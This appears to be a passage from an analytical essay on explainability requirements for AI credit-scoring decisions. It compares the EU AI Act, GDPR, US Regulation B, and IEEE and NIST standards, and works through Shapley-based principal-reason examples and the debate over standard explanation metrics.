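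If the lender sent the applicant the exact formula for the model's score, the explanation would be perfectly faithful but would probably fall short of the Court's standard. "With lower debt and no missed payment, the model would have granted the loan" fits the Court's suggestion much better, and a third party can check it by running the model once. If the lender claims that the details are a trade secret, the judgment requires it to show them to the data protection authority or a court, even if the applicant never sees them. The authority or court then weighs the lender's interests against the applicant's.

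The GDPR right is narrower than Article 86 because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose staff really reconsider each refusal may therefore fall outside it, although the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer bases on the system's output, even if not solely, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

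### Principal reasons in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must give its "principal reasons". Congress introduced this duty in the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets the detailed rules. According to the official interpretation quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

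Regulation B also rules out statements that an applicant merely failed to reach a qualifying score. The empty letter in the reader experiment ended with "your score did not meet our requirements", so it would fail this rule no matter how satisfied its readers were.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 clarifying that complex algorithms don't weaken a lender's duty to give accurate reasons. It withdrew them in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, it published a rule removing the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended that. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notice requirements, their official interpretation and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic all remain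 in force. Lenders must therefore still meet this duty when their models are complicated.

| Provision | Who gets the information | What a third party could test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The lender, from the vendor | Whether the instructions contain the listed items |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | Whether the lender described the system's role correctly |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The applicant, if the decision is automated | Whether changed data lead to the result that the explanation predicts |
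| Regulation B | The applicant | Whether the model scored the named factors, but "principal" needs a definition first |

The tests in the last column are inferences from the legal texts, which don't prescribe any of them.

### What the standards add

A technical standard could turn these general duties into specific tests. IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closest to doing this. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Alan Winfield and colleagues described the scale for users in 2021, when the standard was still a draft. The table applies that scale to the car that stops at roadworks.

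| Level | What the driver gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the car behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A way to ask why the car has just stopped |
| 4 | A way to ask what the car would do in some other situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the driver and the context |

A third party can test for these levels by checking whether the car has the function, which makes the standard more concrete than the AI Act. But like the six levels of self-explainability that Beyer and colleagues proposed, these levels don't show whether the explanations are accurate. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information, yet a car could have the Level 3 function and give wrong answers. To test their accuracy, an assessor would still have to change the controller and replay the drive. The standard also doesn't prescribe one level for every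 system, so someone has to choose the pass mark for each group.

NIST's 2021 report, the final version of NIST IR 8312, is less specific. Two of its four principles are meaningfulness and explanation accuracy. The third, "explanation", is that a system supplies a reason or evidence for its output. A false reason would satisfy this principle taken alone. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system operates only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. A useful test of this principle is to send the lender's model an application unlike any in its training data and see whether it still gives a confident decision. The report doesn't specify test cases or a pass mark, so whoever applies the principles has to choose them.

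ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes methods of explanation and relates them to what different stakeholders want. It can help the lender choose a method, but a third party couldn't use it to pass or fail the resulting letter.

The European harmonised standards should eventually matter most. If the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026, legislators cited delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission must also issue guidelines on several of the Act's requirements, including Article 13.

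The standard's drafters will have to make decisions that the legislators avoided. Walke and colleagues, cited by Leue and colleagues, concluded that the AI Act's rules are so abstract that specific metrics for explainability are hard to derive from them. If the standard only repeats the Act's general wording, companies will be presumed to comply without anyone having tested an explanation.

### Choosing the principal reasons

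The US duty is old enough for lenders to have developed detailed procedures, and the official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable ones. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results. An auditor could compare the results, but the interpretation doesn't define "substantially similar".

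These examples suit a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. The lender's model isn't like that, because short employment adds 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the other signs. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for more complex models, proposed by Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has three steps:

1. It groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
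2. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference between their scores among the factors, using a version of the Shapley value called B-Shap.
3. It names the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues use their faithfulness functional to show which choices this involves, and ask which of them the law supports.

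The first choice is the reference applicant. Suppose the lender's refusal score p is a predicted probability of default. Nair and colleagues' procedure uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at the threshold of 0.5 and about 2.20 for the applicant's score of 0.9. For the applicant with all three warning signs, B-Shap gives these contributions:

| Reference applicant | Score used | High debt | Missed payment | Short employment |
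|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | Raw score | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.233 |
| No warning signs | Log-odds | 1.465 | 1.465 | 1.465 |
| Short employment only | Raw score | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Short employment only | Log-odds | 1.792 | 1.792 | 0 |

With the first reference, the three signs tie exactly on the log-odds. The lender could name any two of them and claim to have followed the procedure, and two of the three possible notices would include short employment, which never changes a decision. With the second reference, only the debt and the missed payment matter, whichever score the lender uses.

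Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference near the decision boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approved her, and one of the official examples uses applicants close to the passing mark. The notice is also meant to teach the applicant where she fell short, which is easier to see by comparing her with someone who barely qualified than with an ideal borrower. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

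This argument is convincing, and it helps the lender's compliance officer, who didn't know whether short employment belonged on her list. The approved profile closest to the threshold is the applicant whose only warning sign is short employment. She got a loan despite it, so it is a poor candidate for a principal reason. (Her score of 0.2 is still far from 0.5, because this small model has no approved profile closer to the threshold.)

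#### Factors that act together

The second choice, which the law doesn't settle, is how to treat factors whose effects depend on one another. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap divides the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

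This counts against B-Shap if the notice should help people find errors and make useful changes. One alternative, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, would work in this example, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that it fails when either of two factors is enough for a penalty. The lender's model has this structure, so a notice with one reason would name the applicant's short employment.

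The lender could instead name the smallest set of factors whose correction would have led to approval, as its own letters are meant to do. This fits the educational purpose well, but Regulation B doesn't require it, and some applicants will have several such sets of the same size. The set could also leave out a factor that contributed heavily to the score, and someone might argue that this factor was a principal reason.

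Shanklin and colleagues leave other choices for future work, including how to judge the model's response to each comparison and how to combine the results. They also fix the number of reasons in advance. Official commentary suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help them, but it doesn't set a number for each case.

A US lender's notice that lists "high debt" and "missed payment" would probably satisfy Regulation B without telling the applicant that she has to fix both, though the lender is free to tell her.

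### Should explanations have a standard metric?

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that regulators need standard, reliable metrics for explanations. Studies use different metrics, which makes their results hard to compare, and developers can adjust a metric's settings until their method does well. Seth and Sankarapu also think existing tools are too limited, because the benchmark M4 measures faithfulness but not robustness, OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, and Quantus does not reliably match human judgment. They want researchers, companies and regulators to agree on metrics that are hard to manipulate and on benchmarks for sectors such as healthcare and finance.

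Seth and Sankarapu cite Article 13 as evidence that such metrics are needed, but the article requires metrics for accuracy, not for explanations. Their practical argument is stronger. Without an agreed test, the lender can report either sufficiency or comprehensiveness, depending on which favours its letters. A regulator would remove much of this freedom by fixing the measure, the model output and the length of the letter.

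But once passing depends on a metric, developers have a reason to optimise for it. Suppose a regulator required letters that give two reasons to have the best possible sufficiency on the raw score. The system would then cite the applicant's debt and short employment, because an application with only those two signs also scores 0.9. If she fixed both, the missed payment would remain, and the model would refuse her again with a score of 0.6. The letter citing debt and the missed payment would have helped her, but it has worse sufficiency.

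Seth and Sankarapu recognise this danger and list explanations optimised for a metric as a form of manipulation. They propose metrics that are adaptable and resistant to tampering. But adaptability makes a common standard harder to set, because a metric that changes with each sector and use can't easily compare systems across them. A regulator might do better to keep the claim and the testing procedure fixed but choose new loan applications for each audit. A lender could still train its system to make true predictions about such applications, but that would benefit the applicants too.

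#### Evidence of performance instead

Other critics doubt that explanations should be a condition for using AI. In a 2019 article on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They also use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding its effects. Evidence that these treatments worked justified their use. He argued that a system's accuracy and reliability, tested in the setting where people will use it, should take priority over explanations.

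Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and that people usually want it as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue more directly. For example, an auditor who suspects a lender of bias can examine its training data and compare its decisions across groups without understanding the model. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reliably tell a doctor whether to trust a prediction about one patient. A heat map may highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing what the model found there, and the doctor may assume the model found what she would have looked for. They recommended validating the model thoroughly, but accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors examine it.

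These arguments are strong when the question is whether to deploy a system. The studies of real users also support them, since explanations sometimes made people accept wrong advice. A hospital would have good reason to prefer a well-tested model without explanations to a poorly tested one that produces convincing heat maps.

But someone contesting a single refusal needs to know what to dispute. Suppose another applicant's only warning sign is a missed payment that the credit bureau recorded by mistake. The model gives her a score of 0.6 and refuses her the loan. With the correct record she would score 0.1 and get it. A validation study might show that the model is right about 95% of applicants, but she couldn't tell from it whether she is one of the other 5%, and correcting her file would barely change the 95% figure. A notice that names the missed payment would let her find the error and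 dispute it.

Krishnan's approach suggests the reply that the lender could let the applicant see her data, correct mistakes and have the model run again. This would work well for a file with three entries. If the file had hundreds, she would need to know which ones mattered, and a list of reasons supplies that information. Running the model again with a corrected entry would itself produce an explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested.

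The comparison with medicine also has limits. In a drug trial, researchers can observe both the patients who get the drug and those who don't. A lender doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has incomplete evidence about how accurate its refusals are. Doctors also usually want the same outcome as their patients, whereas a lender may prefer to give a reason that the applicant can't contest.

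Performance evidence and stated reasons are both useful against discrimination. Group statistics can reveal a pattern that no single notice would show. According to legislative history cited by Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That can work only if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise, a lender that refused someone because of her race could cite her debt in the notice. Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, so statistics about results alone probably carry less weight under it, and the accuracy of the stated reasons matters more.
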